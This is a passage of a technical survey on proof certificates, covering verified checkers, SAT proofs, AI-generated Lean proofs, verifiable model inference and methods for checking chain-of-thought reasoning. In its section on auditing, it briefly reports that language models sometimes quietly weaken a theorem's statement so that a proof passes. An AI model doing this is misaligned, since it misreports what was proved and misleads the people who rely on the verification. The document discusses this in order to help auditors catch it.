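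Keel is also faster than BCF's checker, which it replaces, on larger certificates. Both take about 12 to 13 microseconds for 98.6% of certificates. For the rest, which are larger, the median is 55 microseconds with Keel and 110 with BCF's checker. Keel is faster mainly because it stores each term only once, so it can compare two terms by comparing their positions. Maintaining the budgets adds about 2% to the time for the ten largest certificates. Peak memory use rises from 10 to 13 kilobytes for the median certificate, and from 8.48 to 9.54 megabytes for the largest.

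### What the recipient still has to trust

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a certificate's acceptance to guarantee that the claimed property holds. Most of it falls into four categories.

Necula and Lee's proof checker was about five pages of C. Keel's is 6,600 lines, but its proof means that nobody has to trust those lines directly. Users still have to trust Lean, the definitions used in the theorems, a 268-line program that prints the C code, and the C compiler.

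The proof shows only that the program obeys the published policy. If the precondition mistakenly allows writes to an address, a program that writes there will pass the check.

Checking a proof safely also depends on the meaning assigned to the code. Necula and Lee's model of the processor leaves out its cache, timing and interrupts, so a proof in that model cannot rule out leaks through timing. The recipient must also trust the program that derives the proof obligations. Appel (2001) reports in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that one implementation used 23,000 lines of C for this, and a bug there could make the recipient check a proof of the wrong formula. Keel still relies on the eBPF verifier to produce the right formula.

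The processor must behave as the model describes, and the code in memory must still be the code that the recipient checked.

Appel's alternative removes the program that derives the obligations. The recipient defines each machine instruction as a relation between the states before and after it, with no next state for forbidden operations. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state. The producer must prove this directly, along with any rules for reasoning about programs that the proof uses. The trusted base is then a general proof checker, the instruction definitions and the policy. The definitions took about 1,600 lines of logic for a large part of one real processor. The project's proofs already ran to about 30,000 lines, but the recipient doesn't have to trust them.

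### Small kernels, assumptions and independent checkers

Keel's own proofs also came largely from an untrusted source. Cai and colleagues developed them with help from two AI tools, Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon. The proof connecting the C program to the specification has 52,398 lines. Lean checks every proof, so a mistake by the AI tools could not make a false theorem pass unless Lean had a bug.

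Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq can safely check proofs from untrusted sources because they separate the search for a proof from the final check. Most of their code helps people find and write proofs. A much smaller part, the kernel, checks the finished proof against the rules of the logic. A bug elsewhere in the system can produce a bad proof, but the kernel should reject it. For the same reason, the search can include a language model. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how Claude took four days to write a 7,800-line Rocq proof about a compiler. Its human collaborator gave guidance in ordinary language but wrote none of the proof code.

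The kernel checks that a theorem follows from its axioms, but someone still has to check that the axioms are acceptable. Anyone could declare "the ledger never spends more than 100" as an axiom and then prove it in one line. Lean and Rocq therefore have commands that list every axiom a theorem depends on. In Lean, the list also reveals missing proofs, because their placeholder, `sorry`, counts as an axiom. Some shortcuts accept the result of compiled code without having the kernel repeat the calculation, so the compiler must also be trusted.

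The theorems about Keel's checker depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The theorem relating its C code to an established mathematical model of C needs two more axioms, one for external functions and one for assembly code embedded in C. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* lists the assumptions behind another Lean proof. One is an axiom that stands in for the function `size_of`, which gives the amount of memory a type uses. That proof is also about a remodelled version of the Linux code, and a list of axioms would not show this.

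An auditor must therefore read the theorem and its definitions as well. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that language models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. For the ledger, a model might add the assumption that nobody orders more than 100 in total. The proof would then be valid and use no suspicious axioms, but it would not cover larger totals, which are the case that matters.

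Independent checkers guard against bugs in the kernel. Lean can export a finished proof for a separately written program to check, so a false theorem would have to get past both the kernel and the checker. Such checkers are not always small. *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* counts more than 5,000 lines in one of them, including imported modules, compared with 362 in a checker for the older prover Otter. According to Lean's website, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark for independent checkers, opened in April 2026. A second checker can catch a faulty proof step that the first one missed, but it would also accept the weakened ledger theorem, because that proof is valid.

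## What do certificates cost to produce, store and check?

To use a certificate, someone has to write the specification (the precise statement of the property to be established), find the certificate, store or send it, and check it. One of these four tasks can be tiny while another is enormous. For example, Necula and Lee's computer checked each packet filter's proof in a millisecond or two, but they had to find the loop invariant for their checksum routine by hand.

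### Invariants and logs

The ledger's invariant, "spent + pending ≤ 100 and pending ≥ 0", fits on one line and covers every run, however long. The alternative, a log that records a justification for each step of a single run, grows by 8.6 gigabytes a day at 1,000 steps a second and 100 bytes per step.

A log is easier to produce because, like Schneider's monitor, it needs no invariant. A checker that follows the run live can discard each entry after reading it and keep only the current state, but then nobody else can check the run later.

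### Proofs that a formula has no solution

SAT solvers look for true-or-false values that make a formula true, and they produce some of the largest certificates ever checked. The formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, and each clause is a list of alternatives joined by "or". If the solver finds values that work, they are the certificate. If there are none, the solver can output a list of new clauses, each following from the earlier ones, until two clauses contradict each other.

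Take these four clauses:

- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or c
- not a or not c

The proof needs only one new clause, "a". The checker confirms it by assuming that a is false. The first clause then forces b to be true and the second forces b to be false, so a must be true. Then the third clause forces c to be true and the fourth forces c to be false, so no values satisfy all the clauses.

Proofs of this kind can be far longer than the statement of the problem. In *Schur Number Five*, Heule (2018) asked how far one can colour the whole numbers from 1 upwards with five colours so that a, b and a + b never all have the same colour (a and b may be equal). With two colours, the limit is 4. If 1 is red, 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4. Then 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. The number 5 cannot be red because 1 + 4 = 5, and it cannot be blue because 2 + 3 = 5.

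Five colours are enough to colour the whole numbers from 1 to 160 so that no solution of a + b = c has all three numbers in the same colour, but they are not enough for the numbers from 1 to 161. The certificate for 160 is a list of 160 colours, which fits in 60 bytes. The proof that 161 is impossible takes up two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. A formally verified checker confirmed the proof.

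Storage limits affect ordinary solver runs too. According to the SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT*, a few runs in the 2014 contest produced proofs of more than 100 gigabytes, the local storage limit. The organisers stopped accepting one older type of proof, partly because it took up too much space. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* (2026) still requires every solver in the main track to output a proof whenever it reports that a formula has no solution. In 2025, that track had 26 sequential solvers and 400 formulas.

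Checking can take longer than solving. The 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition allowed most solvers one hour of processor time per problem, but allowed the checker five hours. Proofs could be up to 100 gigabytes. These limits don't show how long a typical check takes.

Checking can be slow partly because a solver may list its new clauses without naming the earlier clauses that each one follows from, so the checker has to search for them. Adding these references makes the proof larger but the check faster and simpler. In the SAT Competition's checking pipelines, an untrusted program therefore adds the missing references, and a formally verified checker then tests the result.

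The length of a proof also depends on which kinds of step are allowed. Suppose 11 pigeons must fit into 10 holes, with at most one pigeon in each hole. For each pigeon and hole, a variable is 1 if the pigeon is in the hole and 0 otherwise. A proof that uses inequalities can add up all the variables in two ways. Each pigeon is in at least one hole, so the total is at least 11. Each hole contains at most one pigeon, so the total is at most 10. These bounds contradict each other, and the argument stays short for any number of pigeons.

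Another proof method, resolution, has only one rule, which derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of the pigeon problem grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. A better format allows short proofs of this problem, but most complexity theorists believe that no format with an efficient checker allows short proofs for all formulas.

Another way to save storage is to check each clause as soon as the solver derives it. This is harder when thousands of solver processes share clauses, because a clause received by one process may depend on another's work. In one design, each process has its own trusted checker, which cryptographically signs every clause it confirms. Other checkers can accept a clause with a valid signature without repeating the derivation. In tests with the solver MallobSat on up to 1,216 cores, this checking added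 less than 33% to the solving time on average.

The research group SAtRes (2026) announced ImpCake in *FMCAD'26*, the first formally verified checker of this type for solvers that share clauses. Live checking keeps no complete proof on disk, so anyone who doubts the result later must trust the original run or repeat it.

### Certificates for circuits

A hardware model checker, a program that proves safety properties of circuits, can supply an inductive invariant as its certificate. The recipient then runs the start, step and goal checks with a SAT solver, and a proof checker can verify the solver's proof that no violation exists.

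The invariant's length does not depend on how long the circuit runs, but it may depend on the method the model checker used. For example, k-induction does not directly produce an ordinary invariant, because it assumes the property for k states in a row. The certificate can instead describe a larger system that stores the last k states, with an invariant requiring that all the stored states satisfy the property and that each is a valid successor of the one before. The certificate for a proof with k = 100 may therefore need about 100 copies of the circuit's state.

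The Hardware Model Checking Competition made certificates mandatory for the first time in 2024. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks et al., 2025) found that the entrants' certificates were compact and that checking them added very little time. The winner, which produced certificates, outperformed the best earlier model checker, which did not. So requiring certificates has not made hardware model checkers slower overall.

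### The labour behind a verified program

A model checker finds its invariant automatically, but people have usually had to write the proofs for large programs. The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. The ratio is lower for CompCert, a verified C compiler, whose proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

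Klein and colleagues (2009), who verified seL4, report that about nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into the proof about seL4 itself. Writing the abstract specification, which the proof shows seL4 meets, took about four person-months, so the proof took more than 30 times as much labour.

Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that language models would change this, because a proof checker catches their mistakes. Two large projects tested the idea within a year.

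In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work began with fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and check for crashes. According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted each existing fuzz test into a specification, and Claude proved that the test program does not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test individually.

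With this approach, the specification takes almost no extra work, because programmers had already written the tests. But the tests cover little of what the library should do, so a function that returns the wrong answer without crashing can still meet the specification. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reported that the guarantees covered 239 starting points in the libraries, so code that none of these tests reach has no guarantee. The proofs also assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking (loading library code when the program starts or runs) and faulty hardware among the things the proofs leave out.

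OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. One line of C usually becomes several instructions, so the ratio of proof to C code would be higher, and far above seL4's. But the attempts to prove the absence of crashes exposed hundreds of errors that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat.

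For stronger properties, somebody has to describe the correct behaviour and test that description. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. But a proof cannot show that this description matches the Python that people use, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

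### Reading what the proof depends on

Google DeepMind's project had a more demanding specification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified parts of libsignal, the software library behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. The properties they proved included forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means the conversation can become secure again after such a theft.

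A person guided one AI agent as it wrote the specifications. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and Lean's kernel checked each proof against the approved specification. The proofs are about the machine code the processor runs, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate them.

The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that readers have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor's instructions work. That is 250 lines of proof for each trusted line, but the trusted part is still three times as long as seL4's C code. The description of the processor could be reused for other programs.

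The proofs cover only a small test program for one-to-one messaging that uses Signal's library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). According to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, they leave out group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing.

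Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that because proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck is now specifications and models. Their example is 16 bug fixes that Claude Opus 5.5 produced after a few short prompts to formalise some code. They accept that the bugs were real, but point out that finding them this way doesn't show that the rest of the code is correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also optimistic about the method, but gains little confidence from hearing that a system has been "formally verified", because people use the phrase for very different things.

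The figures support Tolmach and Klaus. In the seL4 project, the specification took a small part of the total effort. Even if agents write the proof, people still have to decide what the program should do and read the specification that states it.

### How long does a proof have to be?

Line counts don't reliably measure how much a project proved. OpenNET puts the Anthropic project at about 180 million lines, while Keles writes of a billion. For Signal, DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million lines", less than half the figure in the technical report.

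One theorem can have proofs of very different lengths, partly because some authors reuse lemmas more than others. Suppose a proof needs the same 1,000-line argument for 200 different functions. Repeating the argument for each function takes 200,000 lines. Proving it once as a general lemma and applying it in one line per function takes 1,200. Automatically generated proofs can contain a lot of repetition, because producing it takes no human effort and the checker accepts it. Longer proofs take more time to check and more space to store, but their length doesn't make them less reliable.

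The computation needed to find a proof depends on the whole search, including dead ends. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof in 11 days. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2, and Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages. The agents used about six billion output tokens (the word pieces a language model produces), or around 460 for each line of the final proof. In the first attempts, they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively.

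They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which others and stores each theorem's statement and proof in separate files. To use a theorem, an agent needs only its statement, so Lean can check the proofs separately, much as four people could each check one column of Turing's sum.

Failed searches also add to the cost of producing a certificate. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports costs of a few hundred dollars per problem for a system that solved nine of 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list. If each of the 353 attempts cost that much, each solution cost about 39 times as much.

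### Keeping the proof of a long run short

A log of a run is also repetitive, because every entry shows that one more step followed the same rules. Incrementally verifiable computation, which Paul Valiant introduced in 2008, replaces the log with a single short proof, and the system updates this proof after each step.

Suppose the ledger has taken n steps from (0, 0) to a state s, and p is a proof of this. The ledger then takes one more step, to t. The new proof establishes the following statement:

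> For some state s and proof p, the checker accepts p as proof that s comes after n steps, and the rules permit a step from s to t.

Each new proof only has to show one step of the ledger and one run of the checker on the old proof, so it is about as long as the old one. Anyone who accepts the new proof also knows that the checker would have accepted the old one, which covered the proof before it, and so on back to the start. The old proof is then no longer needed.

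The argument is an induction, but proofs this short cannot rule out errors completely. False statements also have proofs that the checker would accept, and the system is secure only because nobody can find them in a realistic amount of time. The existence of an acceptable p would therefore mean very little, so Valiant requires proofs of knowledge, which show that whoever made the new proof had a suitable p.

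A very long chain of such proofs weakens the security argument. Showing that cheating is impossible requires recovering the earlier proofs, one after another, from the party that made the last one, and the effort can multiply at every link. Valiant avoids a long chain by combining proofs in pairs. A proof for steps 1 to 4 and a proof for steps 5 to 8 become one proof for steps 1 to 8, which is the same length as each original. A million steps take only 20 rounds of combining.

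Running the checker inside every proof takes a lot of computation. If a step of the ledger takes ten operations and the checker takes a million, nearly all the work goes into proving that the checker ran correctly. Newer systems such as Nova (Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla, 2021) postpone most of the checking by combining many claims into one and checking only that one at the end.

A simple case shows why combining claims can be safe. Suppose someone claims that two hidden numbers u and v are both 0. The checker picks a random number r and asks for a proof that u + r · v = 0. If both numbers are 0, the sum is 0 for every r. If either is not 0, at most one value of r makes the sum 0. With r chosen from 2^128 possibilities, a false claim has almost no chance of passing.

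The inductive invariant shows that every run that follows the ledger's rules stays within the budget, but not that the computer followed those rules. The cryptographic proof shows that it did, from (0, 0) to the current state. Neither can rule out spending outside the ledger. An operator could also present yesterday's state with yesterday's proof, which remains valid, so the recipient needs another way to tell which state is the latest.

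### Proving that a language model produced an answer

A company could use similar cryptographic proofs to show that a particular language model produced a particular answer. Without such a proof, a customer who pays for a large model cannot easily tell whether the company used a cheaper one.

Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Rūsiņš Freivalds found in the 1970s that checking such a product takes much less computation than calculating it. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of A and B, each with n rows and n columns. The checker chooses a random column r of n zeros and ones, and compares C · r with A · (B · r). If the claim is true, the two results are equal.

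Suppose C has a wrong entry in row i and column j. Switching the jth number in r between 0 and 1, with the others unchanged, changes the difference between the two results in row i. At most one of the two choices can make that difference 0, so a wrong C passes at most half the time. Twenty repetitions with fresh random columns reduce the chance that a wrong C passes to less than one in a million. For n = 4,000, the ordinary method of calculating C takes 64 billion multiplications, while 20 checks take fewer than one billion.

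This check requires access to the matrices. Cryptographic proofs apply related random checks to the whole computation while letting the company keep its model secret. The company first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without revealing them. The proof then shows that weights matching the commitment turn this input into this output.

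Producing the proof takes far longer than producing the answer. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved a full pass through a model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes, although the weights alone take up about 26 gigabytes in a common format. *zkGPT* (2025) needed less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019 that an ordinary computer can run in a fraction of a second. Both results are old by late-2026 standards, but they show that the prover does a great deal of extra work so that the recipient has little to download and check.

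These systems usually replace the model's decimal arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which is easier to prove things about, so the computation in the proof may differ slightly from the one a company normally runs. If the model's words are chosen partly at random, the proof also has to fix the random numbers. Otherwise the company could rerun the model until it got an answer it liked.

Even a perfect proof of this kind does not show whether the answer is good. If the model outputs that 17 is divisible by 3, the company can prove that the model produced that sentence. Proving that an answer is good would require a specification that describes a good answer and a proof that the output meets it. The commitment also does not show how the company trained the model or whether the model is safe to use.

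### How much does each part have to carry?

The cost of storing a certificate can also be split among many places. In a network, each computer, or node, might hold a short label and compare it only with its neighbours' labels. Göös and Suomela (2011), in *Locally Checkable Proofs*, studied how long these labels have to be. If the property is true, some choice of labels must make every node accept. If it is false, at least one node must reject, whatever the labels are. For a connected network of n nodes, the answer depends heavily on the property:

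| Property | Bits per node | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Every node has an even number of neighbours | 0 | None |
| The network is two-colourable | 1 | The node's colour |
| Exactly one node is the leader | About log n | The leader's identity number and the distance to it |
| The network is symmetric | About n² | A map of the whole network |

To verify a two-colouring, each node checks that its neighbours have the other colour. To verify the leader, each node checks that its neighbours name the same leader as it does. It also checks that it is the leader exactly when its distance is 0 and the identity number on its label is its own. If it is not the leader, it checks that some neighbour's distance is smaller than its own by 1.

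If all nodes accept, there must be a leader. A path that starts at any node and keeps moving to a neighbour with a smaller distance must end, because the distance works as a ranking function, and it can only end at a leader. There cannot be two leaders, since all nodes name the same identity number and no two nodes have the same one. In a network with a million nodes, the identity number and the distance together take about 40 bits.

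A network is symmetric if some of its nodes could trade places without changing which places are connected. A map of the entire network is enough to prove symmetry, or any other property that a computer can decide. Each node checks that its neighbours have the same map and that the map shows its own connections correctly. For 1,000 nodes, the map takes about half a million bits, and every node needs a copy.

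Much shorter labels cannot work for symmetry. If two halves with no symmetry of their own are joined by a long chain of nodes, the resulting network is symmetric exactly when the halves are identical. Suppose the networks A–A and B–B had the same labels in the middle of their chains. We could then cut both chains there and join the left part of the first to the right part of the second. Every node would have the same labels around it as before, so every node would accept A–B, which is not symmetric.

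Each possible half therefore needs its own labels in the middle of the chain. There are so many possible halves that telling them apart takes on the order of n² bits, about as many as describing a half in full.

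## Can a language model's written reasoning carry checkable certificates?

Language models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer a hard question. These steps resemble a run in which the state is everything established so far. If a checker could confirm that each step follows from the state before it, the text would be a certificate for the answer. Researchers have tried this with checkers ranging from Lean's kernel to other language models.

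### Proof states in Lean

An unfinished Lean proof has a state made up of known facts and remaining goals. Suppose we want to prove the ledger's goal condition, that spent ≤ 100 follows from the two halves of its invariant. Two steps are enough:

| Point in the proof | Known facts | Remaining goal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | pending ≥ 0 and spent + pending ≤ 100 | spent ≤ 100 |
| After deriving a new fact from pending ≥ 0 | The same, and spent ≤ spent + pending | spent ≤ 100 |
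| After combining the last two inequalities | The same | None |

The invariant of this process is that proving all the remaining goals would prove the theorem. It holds at the start, when the only goal is the theorem itself. Each step preserves it by replacing a goal with others that are enough to prove that goal. When no goals remain, the theorem is proved. Lean then passes the complete proof to its kernel.

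In ordinary prose, it is easy to forget to check that no goal remains unproved. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean. Experts reviewed 137 proofs from its user studies and found 56 fully correct, 57 with at least one wrong step, and 24 incomplete, though every step was correct. A checker that looked only at the steps would accept those 24 incomplete proofs.

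If a model reasons in ordinary language, something also has to translate its reasoning into Lean. *AIProver* (2026) does this for research mathematics. It uses Lean to certify that the kernel accepts the result and that the result contains no placeholders for missing proofs. A judge has to assess the rest. According to *FaithSieve* (2026), a translation can drop an assumption, reverse an implication, weaken the conclusion, or replace the claim with a different one that can be proved.

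*FaithformBench* (2026) uses Lean to test the translators. A valid step should become a true statement, so if Lean refutes its translation, the translator has made a mistake. This test alone would not catch a translator that turned every step into 1 = 1, so testers also need invalid steps, whose translations should be false.

A model can also write both versions together. *LeanPRM* (2026) has a model write proofs in which each small Lean step comes with its own explanation in ordinary language. The explanation must not describe a stronger argument than the one in the Lean step. Lean checks the step, but whether the explanation matches it remains a matter of judgment.

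### Translating each step for a solver

Many questions that people ask language models have no obvious translation into Lean. In *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025), a language model translates each step of reasoning about law or medicine into a logical formula simpler than a Lean statement, and the solver Z3 tests whether the formula follows from those already established. If it does not, the model looks for missing premises in the question, source documents or common sense, and Z3 repeats the test.

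In their example, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Charlie, born in 2005, lives with his parent Bob. The question gives these facts.
2. Charlie is at most 18. Z3 cannot derive this from step 1, so the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year.
3. Anyone aged 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies. This follows from a rule in the source document, which covers everyone under 21.
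4. Charlie qualifies. This follows from the earlier steps.

The state is the list of accepted formulas, and the invariant is that they all follow from the listed premises. Anyone who accepts the translations and the premises must therefore accept the conclusion.

The premises need care because the model searches for any that would make the step follow. Suppose step 2 were the false claim that Charlie is at most 15. Feng and colleagues write that the premise about ages would contradict this, but "at most 18" and "at most 15" can both be true, so Z3 would find only that the step lacks support. If the model then suggested the false premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year minus 3, Z3 would accept the step.

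An optional second check, in which a language model judges the premises, is meant to prevent this. In the tests, it found 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, ran the whole procedure, with these results:

| Questions | Reasoning that passed | Correct answers when it passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
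| Biomedicine | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Passing is a good sign, especially for the logic puzzles, but most of the reasoning did not pass. When the model rewrote failed reasoning using the error reports, pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%. The overall share of correct answers changed by less than two percentage points, so the rewriting mostly made the reasoning easier to check.

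Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, use Lean to check steps of mathematical solutions. GPT-4o writes a theorem that would justify the step, and another model tries to prove it. In one example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the step concludes that its original price was $36. The theorem states that if the sale price is 14.40 and also 0.4 times the original price, then the original price is 36. Lean confirms this, but GPT-4o translated "60% off" into 0.4. If GPT-4o had written 0.6, Lean would have confirmed an original price of $24.

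GPT-4o produced valid Lean statements for 30,809 of 43,652 steps, which is 70.6%, although the paper gives 72.2%. The prover succeeded on 25,017 of these statements, or 81.2%. Another model rated 80.9% of the statements as good matches for the original steps.

Only 56.7% of the proved steps came from solutions with the right final answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps whose proofs failed. The gap is small because a solution with one fatal mistake may contain many correct steps, and because a proof can fail when the translation is bad or the prover is too weak. Liu and colleagues therefore train a small neural network to turn the sequence of outcomes into a score, which they combine with the score from a process reward model.

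Choosing the best of five solutions this way let Llama 3.1 answer 60.0% of questions correctly on a test of high-school mathematics, compared with 58.1% for the best process reward model alone. On average, each step took 1.02 attempts at translation and 6.97 at proof, each a model call. Limiting the prover to eight attempts instead of 16 lowered the average number of proof attempts to 2.67. The method still outputs a score, and it needs about four to eight times as many model calls as a process reward model.

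*Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) uses the Curry–Howard correspondence, which treats a statement as a type and a proof of it as a program of that type. Lean works this way too, but its types can express entire theorems. Perrier's types describe only kinds of numbers and their units, so a program that passes the type check may prove very little.

For example, one problem describes a raspberry bush with 6 clusters of 20 fruit each and 67 single fruit. GPT-5 writes 6 × 20 = 120 and 120 + 67 = 187, and the checker confirms that the units are consistent. It would reject adding raspberries to dollars. But the wrong calculation 6 + 20 + 67 = 93 also has consistent units, because the program labels all three numbers as counts.

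The checker also doesn't require every step to pass, although a single invalid step in a proof can lead to a false conclusion. The strict version accepts a solution if at least 80% of its steps meet their preconditions, at least 80% of its operations have consistent units, and some chain of steps leads from the given numbers to the answer. The relaxed version also requires such a chain but needs only 30% of the steps to pass.

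The strict version worked well as a filter on school word problems. Of the solutions it accepted, 91.6% had the right answer, compared with 42.4% of those it rejected. Perrier also reports that the relaxed version raised overall accuracy to 69.8%, from 19.6% for answers without written reasoning. That baseline is very weak. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the older GPT-4o solved 95% of problems from the same collection with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

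### VeryTrace

Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, divide the checking between an ordinary program and a language model. The state consists of named variables and their current values, such as a robot's position. A model translates the reasoning into four kinds of step:

- **Compute:** The step gives a formula and the new value of a variable. The program evaluates the formula and compares the results.
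- **Assume:** The step introduces a premise, and a model judges whether it is consistent with the problem.
- **Deduce:** The step names its premises and a rule, such as "if A implies B and A is true, then B is true". A model judges whether the conclusion follows.
- **Conclude:** The step gives the final answer, and a model judges whether it follows from the earlier claims.

The program also checks that every step relies only on earlier ones, which rules out circular arguments. Some constraints must hold in every state and others only in the last. The program tests the constraints that are written as formulas, and a model tests the rest.

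Suppose a robot at (2, 1) must reach (2, 4) without entering (2, 3), and the model plans three moves north. The program computes the positions (2, 2), (2, 3) and (2, 4), and finds that the second is forbidden. The model receives this error and can change the route. The process repeats at most five times.

These checks resemble Schneider's monitor more than an inductive proof, because they cover only the states in one plan. That is enough to check the plan if the translation describes the robot correctly. If the translation wrongly assumes that moving north raises the second coordinate, every calculation can be right and the robot will still go the wrong way.

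A translator that has seen the reasoning might leave out a constraint that the reasoning breaks. Zhong and colleagues therefore have a model extract the facts, assumptions and constraints from the problem before a second call translates the reasoning. However, they also instruct the model in the second call to add any assumptions it finds in the reasoning. An unjustified assumption can still get in if the judge finds it consistent with the problem.

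The fairest comparison uses Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, an open model, for every part of every method. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions to check its own answer. In Natural Program, it writes deductive steps and checks each one against its premises. The three tests are the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, 300 robot-planning tasks from LLM-BabyBench, and CLUTRR questions about family relationships in short stories.

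| Method | AIME 2025 | LLM-BabyBench | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 83.3% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 86.7% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| Natural Program | 83.3% | 68.3% | 58.3% |
| VeryTrace | 90.0% | 89.3% | 70.0% |

VeryTrace solves one more AIME problem than Chain-of-Verification. Its gain is much larger in planning, but it shows no gain on CLUTRR. A weaker model, Llama-3.3-70B, solved eight AIME problems with VeryTrace, up from one, but its error reports came from the stronger Qwen model, which may account for part of the improvement.

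Zhong and colleagues also replaced the program's checks of calculations and constraints with a model's judgment. The table shows the effect on accuracy, and how much of this checking the program had been doing:

| Test | Calculations checked by program | Constraints checked by program | Accuracy with program | Accuracy with model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.7% | 10.8% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
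| Planning, small | 62.3% | 43.3% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Planning, medium | 66.0% | 40.8% | 91.0% | 84.0% |
| Planning, large | 71.2% | 35.6% | 82.0% | 77.0% |
| CLUTRR | 2.8% | 0.8% | 69.4% | 67.9% |

The program helped most in mathematics and longer plans. Even without it, VeryTrace beat ordinary reasoning in planning, so much of the gain there came from the structured format and the repeated attempts.

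In another experiment, a single call both extracted the context and translated the reasoning. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.7% on AIME and from 94.7% to 88.4% on small planning tasks, but rose from 69.3% to 70.7% on a sample of CLUTRR.

When Zhong and colleagues tested the verifier alone on school mathematics, it accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. They do not report token counts, but the number of verification calls grows in proportion to the number of steps, and each repair requires a new translation and another round of checks.

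### Theoria

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, leave all the judging to language models but narrow the question that each one has to answer. A state is a list of statements, and the first entry is the answer, which starts out unknown. Each step produces a new list and gives one of three justifications:

- a citation of a theorem, definition or law, which must exist and apply;
- a computation;
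- a fact that the problem states directly.

Under a rule called completeness of change, the justification must account for every difference between the two lists. Any premise it needs must already be in the earlier list.

Suppose one state contains x² = 3x, and the next replaces this with x = 3, citing a computation. Dividing by x requires x ≠ 0, which the earlier state does not include, so a judge should reject the step. The writer has to add x ≠ 0 first and justify it separately. If the problem says that x is positive, the writer can copy that fact in one step and derive x ≠ 0 from it in another. If the problem allows x = 0, no justification will work, because dividing by x loses that solution.

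One model solves the problem using web search, and another rewrites the solution in this format. Separate judges then check the initial state and each step. A filter overrides a rejection if all the objections are pedantic. The system may also add a standard convention as an explicit assumption. If the solution still fails after a limited number of repairs, the system does not certify the answer.

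Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on 185 expert-level problems from a cleaned-up version of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. It certified answers to 105 of them, and 96 of those answers matched the answer key, a precision of 91.4% (95% confidence interval 84.5% to 95.4%). The solver alone was right on 83.8% of all the problems and 72.5% of those that Theoria declined, so certification selected better answers.

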